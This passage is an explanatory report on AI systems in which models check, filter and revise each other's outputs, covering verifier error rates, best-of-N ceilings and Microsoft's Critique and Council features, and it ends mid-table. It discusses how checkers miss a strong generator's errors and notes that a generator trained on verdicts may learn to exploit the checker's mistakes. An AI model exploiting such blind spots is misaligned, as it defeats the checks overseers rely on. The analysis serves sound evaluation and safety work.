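# AI systems in which models check, filter and revise each other's outputs

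## The parts of the system and the ways they are connected

A language model is a program that writes text, and in the simplest products that text goes straight to the user. In many newer products, a second model, or the same model with different instructions, examines the draft and then scores, criticises, blocks or rewrites it. Companies use these arrangements to catch errors in research reports and code, to keep harmful text away from users, and to stop AI agents (models that operate software on someone's behalf) from taking risky actions. Developers also use checking models during training, because a model can grade far more outputs than people can.

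Much of this goes back to work on school mathematics. Cobbe and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family write many solutions to each problem and trained a verifier to pick out the right one. OpenAI explained that a model writing one word fragment at a time could not correct its early mistakes, so a single mistake could ruin the whole solution. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to describe the flaws in a summary, and people who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, used general-purpose language models to grade chatbot answers. Strong models agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another.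 Correctness can be harder to judge than preference, however. On *JudgeBench* (2024), where one of the two responses is objectively wrong, a judge that ran on GPT-4o picked the right one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What each part receives and returns

Researchers use the names of the parts loosely, so it helps to look at what goes into each part and what comes out.

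| Part | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | a task | an answer, a text, code or an action |
| Critic | the task and an output | a text that describes what is wrong |
| Verifier | the task and an output | a verdict (correct or not), or a probability that the output is correct |
| Filter | an output or a proposed action, often with the conversation that led to it | a decision to release or block |
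| Reviser | the task, an output and a critique | a new version of the output |
| Reward model | the task and an output | a number that stands in for human judgement |
| Judge | one or more outputs, with instructions for grading | a score, a verdict or a preference, often with reasons |

"Checker" is the general term for any part of the system that evaluates outputs, whether it is a critic, verifier, filter, reward model or judge. A checker can be a language model or another kind of program, such as one that runs tests on code.

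Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to do most of these jobs, and one of their examples shows how the jobs differ. The source text, a story about a quiet king, ends with thanks to "king Steve", and the question is where the story is set. The answer given is a medieval kingdom. One yes/no task is to judge whether that answer has a flaw, and the label is yes. The critique is a sentence saying that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. Another yes/no task is to judge whether this critique is valid and helpful. The last step is a revised answer, which places the medieval kingdom in Minecraft.

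Saunders and colleagues needed the yes/no task to decide whether a critique was worth asking for. They made their model write a critique of every answer it received, even perfect ones, so they could not judge an answer's quality by whether it had a critique. They also turned the verdict into a score by dividing the probability the model gave to "yes" by the sum of its probabilities for "yes" and "no". If the model puts 0.6 on "yes" and 0.2 on "no", the score is 0.75. Most verdicts from a language model have an underlying score of this kind, and whoever builds the system chooses the threshold.

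Verifiers and reward models overlap the most. *V-STaR* (2024), a paper on training verifiers, describes the 2021 mathematics verifier as an "outcome-supervised reward model". Cobbe and colleagues trained that verifier on solutions sampled from the generator and labelled each one by its final answer alone, so a solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning counted as correct. The clearest difference between the two is that a verifier's score estimates whether an output is correct, while a reward model's score estimates how well people would rate it.

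Judges differ from reward models mostly in how they compare responses. On *JudgeBench*, a judge receives two responses together and names the better one, while a reward model scores each response separately, and the one with the higher score is taken as its choice.

### Four connections

The simplest connection is selection. The generator writes several outputs for the same task, sampled with enough randomness that they differ. The checker scores each one, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-N, where N is the number of outputs. OpenAI, for example, drew 100 solutions for each mathematics problem. Selection never changes an output, so it can't return a correct answer unless the generator has written one.

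A gate handles outputs one at a time. The generator produces an answer or proposes an action, and the filter either blocks it or passes it on unchanged. The designer must choose what happens after a block, such as a refusal message, another attempt or a referral to a person. In auto mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a gate that checks actions before they are carried out.

In a loop of critique and revision, the generator writes a draft, and the critic receives the task and the draft and lists the draft's faults. The reviser, which is often the generator again, receives all of this and writes a new version. The system can stop there or repeat the process for a fixed number of rounds or until the critic finds no more faults. Anthropic's training method Constitutional AI uses such a loop, with written principles as the standard for the critique. Saunders and colleagues also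 had their model rewrite answers without any critique, which they called direct refinement. Any claim that the critique in a loop helps needs that comparison, because a second attempt may improve a draft even without one.

In a panel, several peer models receive the same task and each produces its own answer. They may then read one another's answers and revise their own, vote, or pass all the answers to a judge that chooses, merges or summarises them. In debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for the supervisor, two models argue against each other in front of a judge.

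Builders combine these freely. A coding product might generate five programs, run tests to select one, put it through a round of critique, and filter the result.

### Choices that every designer faces

The checker and the generator can be the same model or different models. Saunders and colleagues trained one model for both roles so that the critic could use any information the generator had about its own mistakes. But if the model has learned something false, that error affects both its outputs and its checks. A checker from another company may not share the error, although two different models can also make the same mistake more often than chance would predict (correlated errors).

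The designer also decides what goes into the checker. It may receive only the finished answer, or also the generator's reasoning or the documents the generator consulted. A checker that receives a report without the cited pages can detect a missing citation, but not a contradiction between a claim and the page it cites. The checker's instructions also affect how it judges. On *JudgeBench*, one type of judge picks a response directly, while another first writes its own answer to the question and then compares both responses with that answer.

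Systems also differ in how they use the checker's verdict. At run time, a verdict affects one output, and the check must be run again for each new output. In training, verdicts change the generator itself, which can then work without the checker but may also have learned to exploit the checker's mistakes. The same verifier can be used both at run time and in training. Researchers also use judges to compare systems on a benchmark, where the verdict changes neither the output nor the model.

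### Two error rates

A checker can go wrong by letting a bad output through or by rejecting a good one. Suppose a generator produces 100 outputs, 80 of them good, and a checker sorts them as follows.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Bad outputs | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of bad outputs that the checker accepts, here 5 of 20, or 25%. The false rejection rate is the share of good outputs that it rejects, here 8 of 80, or 10%. The checker judges 87 of the 100 outputs correctly, only 7 more than a checker that accepts everything.

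How far a user can trust an output that has passed depends on the share of the generator's outputs that are good, as well as on the checker's two error rates. Of the 77 accepted outputs, 5 are bad, or about 6%, compared with 20% before the check. If the generator gets a harder task, on which only 20 of its 100 outputs are good, and both error rates stay the same, the checker accepts 18 good outputs and 20 bad ones, so more than half of what passes is bad. The outputs a checker accepts can therefore be reliable on easy tasks and unreliable on hard ones, even if its error rates are the same on both.

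When the checker returns a score, the operator can choose the threshold an output must meet to pass. A stricter threshold lets fewer bad outputs through but also rejects more good ones. A bank that screens payments and a company that runs a creative-writing tool would presumably choose different thresholds.

"False positive" has opposite meanings in papers on verifiers and papers on filters. In verifier papers, "positive" means that the checker judged the answer correct, so a false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepted. In filter papers, "positive" means that the checker judged the output harmful, so a false positive is a harmless output that the filter blocked. A low false positive rate therefore means few missed errors for a verifier and little needless blocking for a filter. The rest of this report uses "false acceptance" and "false rejection", whatever terms the original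 papers use.

### Microsoft's Critique and Council

Researcher is an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work. It searches the web and a customer's own files and writes a report with citations. In March 2026 Microsoft added two features that use more than one model, which it announced in the blog post *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026).

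With Critique, one model plans the task, searches and writes a draft, and a different model reviews it. According to Microsoft's support page, OpenAI's GPT writes the report and Anthropic's Claude makes the second pass. The reviewer uses a rubric, a list of grading criteria, to check whether the sources are reputable, whether the report covers what the user asked for, and whether every key claim has a precise citation. Microsoft insists in its post that this does not make the reviewer "a second author", but the reviewer also generates the enhanced report, so Claude both critiques and revises the draft. The draft doesn't go back to GPT, and the post describes no step that could withhold a bad report. In a statement in Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Researcher Agent Now Uses GPT and Claude*, Microsoft said it expects the workflow to run in both directions in future.

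Council is a small panel in which GPT and Claude receive the same question at the same time and each write a complete report. A judge model then compares the reports and summarizes where they agree, where they diverge and what each one adds. Microsoft's *MC1265765* (2026), a notice to administrators, calls this summary a "cover letter". According to Microsoft's page on Model Council, the user keeps both reports in full. When the two models disagree about a fact, Council shows the disagreement and leaves the user to work out which is right. This takes longer than reading the single text produced by Critique, which would settle the disagreement, rightly or wrongly, before the user saw it.

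Microsoft tested Critique on a benchmark that Zhong and colleagues (2026) introduced in *DRACO*. They adapted its 100 research tasks from requests to a competing product, Perplexity Deep Research. Each task has about 39 criteria, which human experts drafted and reviewed with a language model's help. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. A judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet. The score is the sum of the weights of the met criteria divided by the sum of all positive weights, limited to between 0% and 100%. For example, if a rubric gives 10 points for the right figure, 5 for the right source and minus 10 for unsupported claims, a report with the right figure but the wrong source scores 10 out of 15, or 67%. If that report also makes an unsupported claim, its score falls to 0%.

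By Microsoft's own measurement, Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points more than Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, the best system in the original paper. The standard error was 1.90 points, so the gap could plausibly be from about 3 to 11 points. In the same post, Microsoft also gives the gain as 13.88%, which is the 7.0 points as a percentage of Perplexity's score of 50.4. Petri reports 13.8% without giving the baseline. TechRadar's *Microsoft and OpenAI are making AI research tools smarter* gives Researcher's absolute score, 57.4%.

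That score depends heavily on which model is the judge. Microsoft used GPT-5.2, the strictest of the three judges Zhong and colleagues tried. The same Perplexity system got 50.4 from GPT-5.2, 70.5 from Gemini-3-Pro and 75.5 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The top four systems kept their order under all three judges, but lower down OpenAI's o3-based research agent and Claude Opus 4.5 changed places. The choice of tasks may also have helped Microsoft a little. The benchmark's developers started from requests where Perplexity's users had been dissatisfied, and they sent a task back for revision if Perplexity's system scored above 90% on it. The Decoder's *Microsoft rolls out Copilot Cowork more broadly* points out that the comparison also leaves out OpenAI's newer research agent, which runs on GPT-5.

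The comparison with the earlier, single-model version of Researcher is more telling. Microsoft reports gains over that version of 3.33 for breadth and depth of analysis, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. It found significant improvements in eight of the ten subject areas, all except academic questions and searches for hard-to-find facts. If these gains are on the same scale as the seven-point lead over Perplexity, the review step probably accounts for less than half of that lead. The post doesn't include a run in which GPT reviews its own draft, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from using a different model and how much from a second pass of any kind.

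Both features were still in preview in the summer. In August, Microsoft's roadmap entry for Critique, *RM558538* (2026), listed the feature as "in development", with general release planned for December 2026.

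## Whether checking an answer is easier than producing one

A checker is worth adding only if it can recognise mistakes that the generator couldn't avoid. That is easy to believe when the checker is the stronger of the two models, but often it isn't. Saunders and colleagues used one model for both roles, and a company that wants to check its best model may have nothing stronger to check it with. The case for a checker that is no stronger than the generator rests on a short argument:

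- Recognising a correct answer is easier than finding one.
- Language models share this asymmetry, so a model can often tell right answers from wrong ones on questions that it can't reliably answer.
- A checker no stronger than the generator can therefore still improve the output.

### Puzzles that are hard to solve and easy to check

Finding numbers among 14, 23, 31, 38, 45, 52, 67 and 79 that add up to exactly 150 takes some trial and error, because there are 256 possible selections, but anyone can check in seconds that 31, 52 and 67 work. With 50 numbers, there are more than a quadrillion possible selections, but checking one still takes at most 49 additions.

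Computer scientists put a problem in the class P if a program can solve it in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it. One version of the knapsack problem, which involves selecting numbers from a list, is NP-hard when the numbers can be large. This means that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every problem in NP. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) turns this problem into a writing task. A model writes a string with one digit for each number in the list, a one to select the number or a zero to leave it out. A program can quickly check any finished string, but producing a valid one is NP-hard.

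Botta and colleagues also calculated how much less a generator would have to write if a checker could judge unfinished answers. Suppose the only acceptable output is a string of 20 zeros, and the generator picks each digit, 0 or 1, at random. If the checker can judge only finished strings, the generator writes about 21 million digits on average before one passes. If the checker can reject each wrong digit as it comes, the average falls to 40. The calculation assumes a perfect checker, but such a checker may be as hard to build as a solver. In the number puzzle, deciding whether a partial selection can still reach 150 means solving the same puzzle with the numbers that remain.

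For some tasks, checking an answer is harder than producing one. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, give an example with graphs, which in mathematics are sets of points with lines between some of them. Producing two graphs with different structures is trivial, since one can be drawn with three lines and the other with four. Checking whether an arbitrary pair differs can be much harder, because the same graph can look different when its points are moved and renamed. Two graphs of 20 points each allow more than two quintillion ways of matching the points up. Simple counts don't always reveal a difference either. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, with two lines at every point, but their structures differ. Chandak and colleagues call this check NP-hard, but nobody has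 proved that it is, although nobody has found a method that is provably fast on every pair.

Whether checking is easier than producing depends largely on how many answers are acceptable. If only one is, anybody who can solve the problem can also check a proposed answer, by solving it and comparing. Somebody who can check but not solve may have to go through an enormous number of candidates. As the share of acceptable answers grows, producing one gets easier. If one candidate in four is acceptable, random guessing with a reliable checker takes four attempts on average. Chandak and colleagues compare this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit but its exact edge can be hard to define. Checking doesn't always get harder as more answers become acceptable, though. For example, half of all whole numbers are odd, and you can check whether a number is odd by looking at its last digit.

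The number puzzle is a poor guide to the many language model tasks that have many acceptable answers and no simple rule for recognising them. For example, the writer of a research report can choose claims that are easy to support and leave out the rest, while a reviewer has to check whatever claims the report contains.

### How well models check what they can't produce

The theory of P and NP compares the time programs need to find an answer with the time they need to check one, and it assumes that the check is always correct. A language model's check is generated text and can be as mistaken as any other, so researchers have to measure whether checking an answer is easier than producing one for these models too.

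Researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" for two quantities. The simpler one is the difference between how often a model judges answers correctly and how often it answers correctly. The other is the improvement that comes from using its judgments. In *Mind the Gap*, Song and colleagues (2025) studied models that check their own outputs, filter or reweight them according to the verdicts, and then train on the result. The gap here is the average quality of the outputs after filtering minus the average quality before it. It largely determines how far a model can improve itself, and Song and colleagues found that a variant of it grows steadily with the amount of computation used in a model's initial training.

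For a checker that only accepts or rejects, the improvement is easy to write down. Let p be the share of the generator's answers that are right, a the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and b its false acceptance rate. Then

gap = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b) − p = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, call this the "verification gain" and average it over problems. In the earlier example of 100 outputs, where p was 0.8, a was 0.9 and b was 0.25, the gain is 13.5 percentage points, while the simpler measure gives only 7. Under this formula, a checker helps whenever a is larger than b, no matter how bad it would be at answering the question itself. The gain shrinks towards zero when the generator is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

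In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether checking is easier than solving in very difficult mathematics. They gave 80 recent olympiad-level problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 and kept 200 of the solutions. Mathematicians then spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps, counting a step as wrong if it built on an earlier mistake. About 58% of the steps were correct. When each model judged its own solutions, it nearly always judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had got right when solving the problems.

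That is a low bar, because a checker that calls every step correct will agree with the mathematicians on exactly the steps that the generator got right, and so will tie with the generator without detecting any mistakes. The weaker checkers came close to doing this. The summary scores in *Hard2Verify* imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps and 86% of the wrong ones. It would still have agreed with the mathematicians on about 63% of all steps, which is more than the 58% that were correct. By the same calculation, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted about 56% of the wrong steps and GPT-5 about 21%. GPT-5, the best checker, therefore recognised most of the mistakes in mathematics at this level, but GPT-4.1, an older model, would have been almost useless as a safeguard.

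*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats reasoning as a path from a starting point to a conclusion. The generator has to find the whole path, while the checker only has to follow it and test each step. Checking could therefore be easier, but only if the checker follows the steps. Zhou and colleagues examined the reasoning that checkers wrote before their verdicts and found that checkers tend to solve the problem themselves and then compare answers. In 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems, the checker's own solution contained a mistake. A checker that solves the problem again is repeating the generator's work and may make the same mistakes.

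Checking an answer is far easier when the correct answer is available. Chandak and colleagues had models check answers to the hardest level of a standard set of mathematics questions, and measured how well each model agreed with a rule-based marking program, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 when it judged answers unaided and 0.98 when it only had to compare them with the correct answer. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 on the comparison. A builder who can supply reference answers, or documents that contain them, may therefore gain more from doing so than from using a larger checker.

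Chandak and colleagues found that, without reference answers, models were about as accurate at checking as at generating, and smaller models were less accurate at checking than at generating. But they scored checking strictly, giving a model credit for a question only if it accepted the right option and rejected every wrong one. A checker that judged each of ten options correctly 95% of the time would earn credit on only about 60% of questions, if its mistakes were independent.

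For plain facts, how much easier checking is than producing depends on how much a model has trained on them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on sentences that stated them. They tested the models with open questions ("What is the cure?") and with yes/no questions about a proposed answer. The models could recognise a fact before they could produce it, and in most cases further training closed the gap. When the models then trained on unrelated facts, the gap opened again, because their ability to produce the invented facts declined faster than their ability to recognise them.

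Commercial models showed the same pattern on real data from 2002 to 2024. Davidson and colleagues asked them about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, which differ greatly in how much people write about them. The models could neither produce nor recognise the right value when there was too little coverage, and could do both when there was a lot. In between, they were better at recognising the right value than at producing it. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but it accepted the right score in 80% of cases and rejected a wrong one in 88%. Some of this difference comes from the format, since a model that knew nothing would get half of the yes/no questions right by guessing and almost none of the open ones.

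A model can also be worse at checking an answer than at producing one. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer to open questions but still accepted the old one as correct too. A checker with this fault would pass an outdated claim that it would no longer write itself.

West and colleagues go further in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), arguing that a model's ability to generate expert work can exceed its ability to understand that work. People usually have to understand a subject before they can produce expert work in it, but a generative model, they argue, learns to produce such work directly. If West and colleagues are right, there is no general reason to expect a good generator to be a good checker.

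### A weak checker over a strong generator

A checker weaker than the generator can still help, so long as it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. How much it helps depends heavily on the generator. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, each judge answers from all 15 to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Most checkers recognised right answers well, especially on easy problems. Their success at recognising wrong answers varied much more, and fell as the generator got stronger. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak generator, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

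The reason seems to be that weak and strong generators make different mistakes. A weak generator often contradicts itself or makes obvious errors. A strong one may overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there, so its solution reads well but reaches a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues confirmed with a separate judge model that obvious errors become rarer as generators improve.

Suppose 60 of a generator's 100 answers are right and the checker accepts all 60. If it also accepts 32% of the wrong answers, as Qwen2.5-72B did with the weak generator, about 82% of the accepted answers are right. If it accepts 83% of the wrong answers, as it did with the strong generator, the figure is about 64%, barely above the 60% without a check. A strong generator's answers may still be more reliable because it makes fewer mistakes to begin with, but passing the check adds very little evidence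 that they are right.

A stronger checker does not always solve the problem either. With strong generators, GPT-4o improved results about as much as the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and neither raised the share of right answers by more than about 10 points. The same was true of the easiest and hardest problems. At medium difficulty, checkers that could solve more problems were clearly better judges, but on hard mathematics their accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

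Filtering helped weak and middling generators most. On a group of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points behind Gemma2-27B, but only 2.5 points behind after GPT-4o had filtered the answers of both. Filtering had a smaller effect over whole sets of problems, mostly closing between 30% and 50% of such gaps. A builder with one strong and one weak model may therefore get better results by using the strong one to check the weak one's answers.

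These are not the newest models, and Zhou and colleagues prompted general-purpose models to check answers instead of training them to, so a specially trained checker might do better. But they found the same trend in models that reason at length, and *Hard2Verify* suggests the same for later systems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were all best at detecting mistakes made by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator of the three.

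Pandit and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest that a checker may not need to be as powerful as the generator, because models judged more steps correctly than they solved. Their results give limited support for this, since the weaker checkers passed nearly everything. Letting a checker reason for longer did help. On a score that weighs both kinds of error, gpt-oss-120B rose from 61 to 75 between its lowest and highest reasoning settings. Taking a majority vote among several quick judgements by gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference.

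A false acceptance rate therefore depends on both the generator and the checker. A company that installs a better generator but keeps its old checker can't rely on the rate it measured on the old generator's mistakes, and should expect the checker to accept a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

### Missing steps

Checkers have particular trouble with omissions. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) took written explanations of moral judgements about images and put a single kind of error into each. They removed a necessary premise, added a contradiction or made up a detail. An explanation with a missing premise might conclude that a man riding off on a bicycle had stolen it, without establishing that it belonged to somebody else.

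Six models that can read images caught 70% to 94% of the contradictions and 50% to 88% of the invented details, but only 30% to 68% of the omissions. People also had trouble with omissions. In a study with 800 participants, they noticed 39% of them, compared with about two thirds of the contradictions and invented details. Omissions are harder to find because the reader has to work out what should have been there, rather than object to a particular sentence. Repeating the check didn't help much. In a test with five attempts per explanation, the checker noticed only 42% of the omissions in any of them.

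Omissions were also the most common error in explanations that the researchers had not altered. These results concern moral reasoning about images, and the rates could be quite different for code or contracts. Still, Pandit and colleagues saw something similar in mathematics. One checker accepted a solution in which Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. It also accepted a proof by cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 had left out a case.

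The checker's instructions greatly affect how many omissions it detects. It detected 31% with a generic prompt to look for errors and 79% with a prompt that listed the types of error, while the false rejection rate stayed at 20%. Park and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked specifically about omissions. This raised detection to 90%, but it also raised the false rejection rate from 20% to 50%.

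## Choosing among many answers with a checker that makes mistakes

Rejecting a correct answer does less harm if the generator can try again, as in best-of-N, where the checker picks one of N answers. With enough tries, even a weak generator may produce a correct answer. But each extra wrong answer gives the checker another chance to accept one by mistake.

### The success rate and its ceiling

Take a verifier that can only accept or reject. It judges all N answers, and the system returns one of the accepted answers at random. If the verifier accepts none, the system returns nothing, which counts as a failure.

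Let p be the chance that any one answer is right, t the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer, and f its false acceptance rate. (In the earlier formula for the verification gain, t and f were called a and b.) Each try then has three possible outcomes:

- The answer is right and the verifier accepts it, with probability a = pt.
- The answer is wrong and the verifier accepts it, with probability (1 − p)f.
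- The verifier rejects the answer, with probability 1 − s, where s = pt + (1 − p)f.

Picking at random among the accepted answers gives the same chance of success as going through the answers in order and returning the first accepted one, since the order has nothing to do with which answers are right. The system returns the third answer, for example, if the verifier rejects the first two and accepts the third. The chance that this happens and the third answer is right is (1 − s)²a. Adding up the chances for all N positions gives

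success = a + a(1 − s) + … + a(1 − s)^(N−1) = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula and extends it to several generators. The part in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The share of accepted answers that are right is a/s. It doesn't depend on N, so it is a ceiling on the success rate.

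The table below gives the results for a verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. The generator is right 20% of the time on the easy task and 1% of the time on the hard one.

| Answers (N) | Easy: at least one is right | Easy: system returns a right answer | Easy: system returns a wrong answer | Hard: at least one is right | Hard: system returns a right answer | Hard: system returns a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
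| 1 | 20% | 18% | 8% | 1% | 0.9% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 54% | 24% | 5% | 3.6% | 40% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% | 29% | 10% | 5.7% | 62% |
| 20 | 99% | 69% | 31% | 18% | 7.5% | 82% |
| 100 | 100% | 69% | 31% | 63% | 8.3% | 92% |

On the easy task, the ceiling is about 69%, and 20 answers are enough to reach it. On the hard task, it is about 8%, because 11 of every 12 answers that pass the check are wrong, however many the generator writes. With a single try at the hard task, the system returns nothing about 89% of the time. With 100 tries, it almost always returns an answer, usually a wrong one.

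Only a better verifier or a better generator can raise the ceiling. Dividing a and s by pt gives

ceiling = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) × (f/t))

so the verifier affects the ceiling only through the ratio f/t. On the hard task, a verifier that accepted every right answer would raise the ceiling only from 8.3% to 9.2%. To reach 90%, the false acceptance rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.1%. If it were exactly zero, as with a sound proof checker, the ceiling would be 100%.

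A false acceptance rate of 10% is optimistic for hard mathematics. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, had experts mark 888 university-level proofs written by models and asked other models to judge them. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted 79% of the valid proofs and 27% of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% and 62%, respectively. At those rates, if the generator is right 20% of the time, the ceiling on accuracy would be about 42% with GPT-5.5 as verifier and 28% with Claude. The proofs were unusually hard to judge, because the researchers had removed those on which a preliminary verifier gave consistent verdicts.

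### More samples in practice

The formula applies to one task at a time, and using a benchmark's average success rate in it gives estimates that are far too high. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% per try on problems from the MATH benchmark. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one right answer on 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

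In the best-known experiment on repeated sampling, *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one answer was right. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They also tried to pick out the right answers by majority vote (returning the most common final answer) and with reward models, but these methods levelled off at around 100 samples. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the method that improved most raised the share of problems answered correctly only from 40.50% to 41.41%, even though the model had by then written a right answer to nearly every problem.

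On programming tasks, Brown and colleagues could check answers automatically, and the results looked much better. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the software issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. But Brown and colleagues used the same tests to select programs and to grade them, so a wrong program that passed counted as a success.

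*The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, as the verifier. It then used a much larger set of tests to check whether the accepted programs really worked. One task was to return only the positive numbers from a list. One program for this task converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the larger set.

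Programs that passed were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. Even with unlimited attempts, some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because their accepted answers were right less often than GPT-4o's single attempt.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that checkers accept a larger share of a strong generator's mistakes. On the HumanEval tests, Iyengar found a false acceptance rate of 1.5% for programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for programs by GPT-4o. Suppose a weak generator with the 1.5% rate is right 10% of the time, a strong one with the 31% rate is right 90% of the time, and the tests accept every right program. Then 88% of the weak generator's accepted programs are right, compared with 97% of the strong one's. The weak generator's mistakes are easier to catch, but it makes so many more of them that more get through for every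 right answer. Even with unlimited tries, it would be right slightly less often than the strong generator is on its first, unchecked attempt (88% compared with 90%).

If a verifier returns a score, the operator can adjust the passing threshold to counter the higher rate at which it accepts a stronger model's wrong answers. Iyengar compared two Llama models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using 19 reward models with fixed thresholds. Sixteen of them accepted more of the stronger model's wrong answers. When he reset the thresholds so that 90% of each model's right answers passed, only nine did, which is about what chance would produce. This adjustment isn't possible with pass-or-fail tests, because they have no threshold.

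### When a wrong answer has a cost

So far, a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer. In practice it is often worse, since a program with a hidden bug can do more damage than an error message. Stroebl and colleagues assigned a value of 1 to a correct program, 0 to returning no program, and a negative value to a wrong program that passed the tests. They drew 200 samples per task, shuffled their order 1,000 times and calculated the average reward for each number of tries.

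Even when computation was not counted, the best number of tries was often small. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number was at most five for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the comparison. With a high enough penalty it was zero, meaning it was best not to use the model at all. Stroebl and colleagues also built a theoretical model of this trade-off, in which a penalty of ten made zero tries best for almost every generator.

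On a single task, the best-of-N formula gives the same ratio of right to wrong accepted answers at every N. Another try is therefore either always worthwhile or never worthwhile, so the formula can't produce a small best number of tries. A finite best number comes from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. The system solves the easy ones within a few tries, so later tries go mostly to hard ones, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong.

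Suppose half the tasks are like the easy one in the table and half are like the hard one, and the system can't tell which is which. If a wrong answer does half as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit is seven tries. If the harm equals the good, the best limit is one try, and if the harm is twice the good, the system shouldn't try at all. The mixture matters more for some generators than for others. Stroebl and colleagues found that errors among accepted programs rose steeply with more tries for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and they could not explain the difference.

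An answer that passes on a late try therefore deserves less trust, even though the verifier's two error rates on each task stay the same. In the mixture above, an answer that passes on the first try is right about 51% of the time. One that passes on the eleventh, after ten rejections, is right only about 25% of the time, because the rejections are evidence that the task is hard.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured this effect in mathematics. They drew up to eight answers per problem from Qwen3-8B, and a verifier compared each final answer with the known solution. They grouped the problems by how many tries it took to get a pass, leaving out those where all the answers so far had passed. Mathematicians with doctorates, who didn't know which group an answer came from, graded 100 accepted answers from each group.

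| Tries needed | Accepted answers that the mathematicians judged wrong |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

With 100 answers per group, the difference between the first two rows could be chance, but the difference between the first and the last is too large to be chance. The mathematicians also marked answers wrong if they reached the right result by faulty reasoning, which a verifier that checks only the result can't detect. Someone who needs only the number would find fewer errors. Faulty reasoning matters more for training, the purpose of the study, because the generator learns from the whole solution. Grading larger samples with two language models showed the same trend but far fewer errors. The stricter model marked 24% of the answers in the last group wrong.

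A system that samples answers until one passes the checker could at least record how many tries each accepted answer took, and send those that took many to a person or a stronger checker.

### Asking the same verifier again

An obvious remedy for a high false acceptance rate is to have the verifier judge each answer several times. A language model's verdict can change from one call to the next, so three calls may give two acceptances and a rejection. The operator then needs a rule for combining the verdicts, such as accepting an answer if any call accepts it, if a majority do, or only if all do.

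The next table shows the effect each rule would have if the verifier's mistakes were independent from call to call. It uses the same single-call rates as before, and the last column gives the ceiling on the hard task.

| Rule | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ceiling on the hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 90% | 10% | 8% |
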